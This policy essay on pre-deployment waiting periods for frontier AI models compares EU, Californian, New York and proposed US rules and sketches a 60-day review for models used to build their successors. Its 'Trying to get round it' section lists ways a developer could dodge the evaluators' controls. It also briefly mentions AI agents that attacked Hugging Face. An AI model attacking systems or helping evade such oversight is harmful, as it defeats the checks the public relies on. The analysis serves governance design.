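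The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, comes closest to a standstill. Companies that want to test certain high-risk systems, such as software for screening job applicants, in real conditions before selling them must wait for approval from a national authority. If the authority doesn't respond within 30 days, the test counts as approved unless national law says otherwise. The makers of the most powerful general-purpose models don't need approval from the European Commission to release them, but they must assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, and notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing a computing threshold. The Commission can later order them to restrict or withdraw a model.

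California's 2025 law on frontier models, SB 53, requires large developers to publish a safety plan and to report on each new model. They can publish that report on the day they release the model, which leaves no time for objections before release. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also relies on published plans and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. The version that New York's legislature first passed would have barred the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

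The US government has so far relied on voluntary measures. The accord that six technology executives signed with President Trump in September is voluntary (AP, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms*, 2026). A June executive order lets developers offer the government up to 30 days' early access to a model and rules out mandatory clearance. Several proposals would go further than these measures.

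| Proposal | Wait | Who could stop a model |
|---|---|---|
| American AI Security Act, a House bill | 30 days, extendable by 30 | the National Security Agency, through recommendations the developer must generally follow |
| Draft by Senate negotiators, September | none reported | the government |
| Anthropic's draft bill | none reported | a federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |
| Amodei's principles | 60 to 90 days before a model helps to build others | the government, through a defined process |

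MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the House bill would let a developer go ahead if the government missed its deadline. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that the Senate draft would also override state AI laws.

Anthropic's draft bill would let the government act only if a model seemed likely to soon cause over $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). No incident that the leading companies have disclosed has done that much harm. The draft would also override some state laws, but Amodei wrote a few weeks later that states should be free to go further in most areas. Mowshowitz agrees in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026).

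Any of these bills would have to survive a filibuster and be signed by a president who has resisted limits on the industry. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) identifies opportunities for bipartisan agreement but calls the scope and timing of any law uncertain. In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) suggest that states may move faster.

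### A waiting rule for one decision

Suppose a legislature wants to slow a company's decision to let a new model work on its successor. The decision is hard to undo because the successor may carry forward an undetected flaw from the first model, and the company can't unlearn what it has learned.

*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, a LessWrong post by annawang (2026), proposes that a company send an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint that identifies the exact version of a model. The company could then use that version only for safety testing until a set number of days had passed, starting at 10 and possibly rising to 90. The post doesn't specify a penalty. The version below builds on this proposal by adding one, and takes its other parts from mechanisms with a longer record.

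| Part | Rule | Borrowed from |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | a company wants to use a model to improve later ones, and the model is substantially more capable than the last one that finished its wait | the post by annawang |
| Gatekeeper | a public agency, whose evaluators inside the company hold one of two keys needed to load the model on research computers | time locks |
| Length | 60 days from the agency's dated receipt, extendable once by 60; one model per company at a time | the EU standstill and US merger review |
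| Publication | a plain summary and the test results on the first day; a substantial change to the model restarts the wait | California's 72-hour rule |
| Emergency route | the agency may release one named model for one incident, and a court must confirm this within seven days | the post by annawang, and Ackerman's renewal rule |
| Penalty | a daily fine, and a ban on selling any model that the company built with the help of one that had not finished its wait | the EU rulings on national laws adopted too early |
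| Expiry | four years, with a public review of every wait one year before | sunset clauses |

Suppose a company files on 1 March and the agency confirms receipt on 3 March. The wait ends on 2 May. If the company retrains the model substantially on 10 April and files the new version that day, the wait ends on 9 June instead. If the agency does nothing by the end of the wait, the company may go ahead, since an understaffed agency could otherwise block a model for years. To refuse a model, the agency must give written reasons that a court can review.

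Sixty days is a guess, but the Hugging Face attack offers some guidance. Outside researchers published their findings 46 days after the attack began, so a 14-day wait would have ended long before then. Investigating an attack is different from testing a model, though, and reviewers who already had access might be faster.

Comparing each model with the last one that completed the waiting period prevents a company from avoiding the wait through a series of small increases. Edwards allegedly used a similar tactic when it split a merger to stay below a threshold. The ban on sales matters more than the fine because, at the merger penalty of $53,088 a day, a company that skipped the whole wait would owe about $3.2 million, a trivial amount for a developer that spends billions on research.

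The expiry date is the part most likely to backfire, because the companies would welcome the end of the rule and could wait for it. But a legislature that is guessing at the length of the waiting period should have to reconsider it, and the review would give legislators a record of what the reviewers had found during each wait.

### Trying to get round it

A company that wants to act first can start using the model before it files. Both keys are on its premises, and its engineers may know how to load a model without them. The evaluators would probably notice a large research project running on an unregistered model, but they might miss a small one. Another weakness is that safety work is hard to separate from other research. For example, a model that fixes a fault in the training software makes the next model both safer and more capable. The rule could require all safety work during the wait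 to happen on separate computers that the evaluators can watch. This would make cheating harder, but people could still disagree about what counts as safety work.

Faking an emergency is harder here than under the good-cause exception, because the company can't certify its own urgency. It would have to persuade the agency, and then a court within a week. A president could still pressure the agency's head. The week before the court rules is also long enough for an attack, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face finished in three days. An early release should therefore cover only the task that justified it.

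Some companies can avoid the restrictions by moving abroad. The ban on sales can apply to any model sold in the country, wherever it was built, much as foreign carmakers must meet local safety standards. A developer that needs American customers would therefore gain little by moving its research to another country. The ban does not affect an investment fund that builds a model for its own trading and does not sell it. It also cannot reach people who download a foreign model that its maker has published for free.

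Limiting each company to one model at a time is meant to keep reviewers from being overwhelmed. A company can finish at most about six waiting periods a year, and if ten companies are covered, the agency never has more than ten models under review at once. A company could still submit 100,000 pages of AI-written test reports with each filing. The agency would do better to run its own tests on the model and treat the paperwork as background, which requires staff who can run those tests and are willing to work on a government salary.

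### The price if rivals do not wait

If every American developer has to wait, none of them loses ground to another, but they may lose ground to Chinese companies. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese models are about six or seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not learn from American work.

| Rule | Estimated delay to superintelligence | Share of a seven-month lead |
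|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | 37 days | about 17 per cent |
| 60-day wait | 126 days | about 59 per cent |

The delays come from Gould and Bostock, and the shares assume that Chinese companies keep the same pace. ChinaTalk expects them to slow down somewhat, because they train on the outputs of American models and copy methods that American companies have shown to work. It concludes that limits on using AI for research would take away a sizable part of the American lead but not all of it. If American companies also held back public releases, Chinese developers would have less to copy and the gap might stay the same.

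The estimate is based on limited evidence about how much copying helps. It also assumes that a country can safely give up some of its lead, which is doubtful if the last few months before superintelligence matter more than the earlier ones. Lifland's solution is to get China to wait as well. The 60-day rule would then not reduce the lead, but it would need a gatekeeper that both governments trusted.

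A rule that delays more capable models by 126 days will also delay some cures by about as long, if those models do speed up medicine. The legislature's review will not count the people who die during that delay. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.
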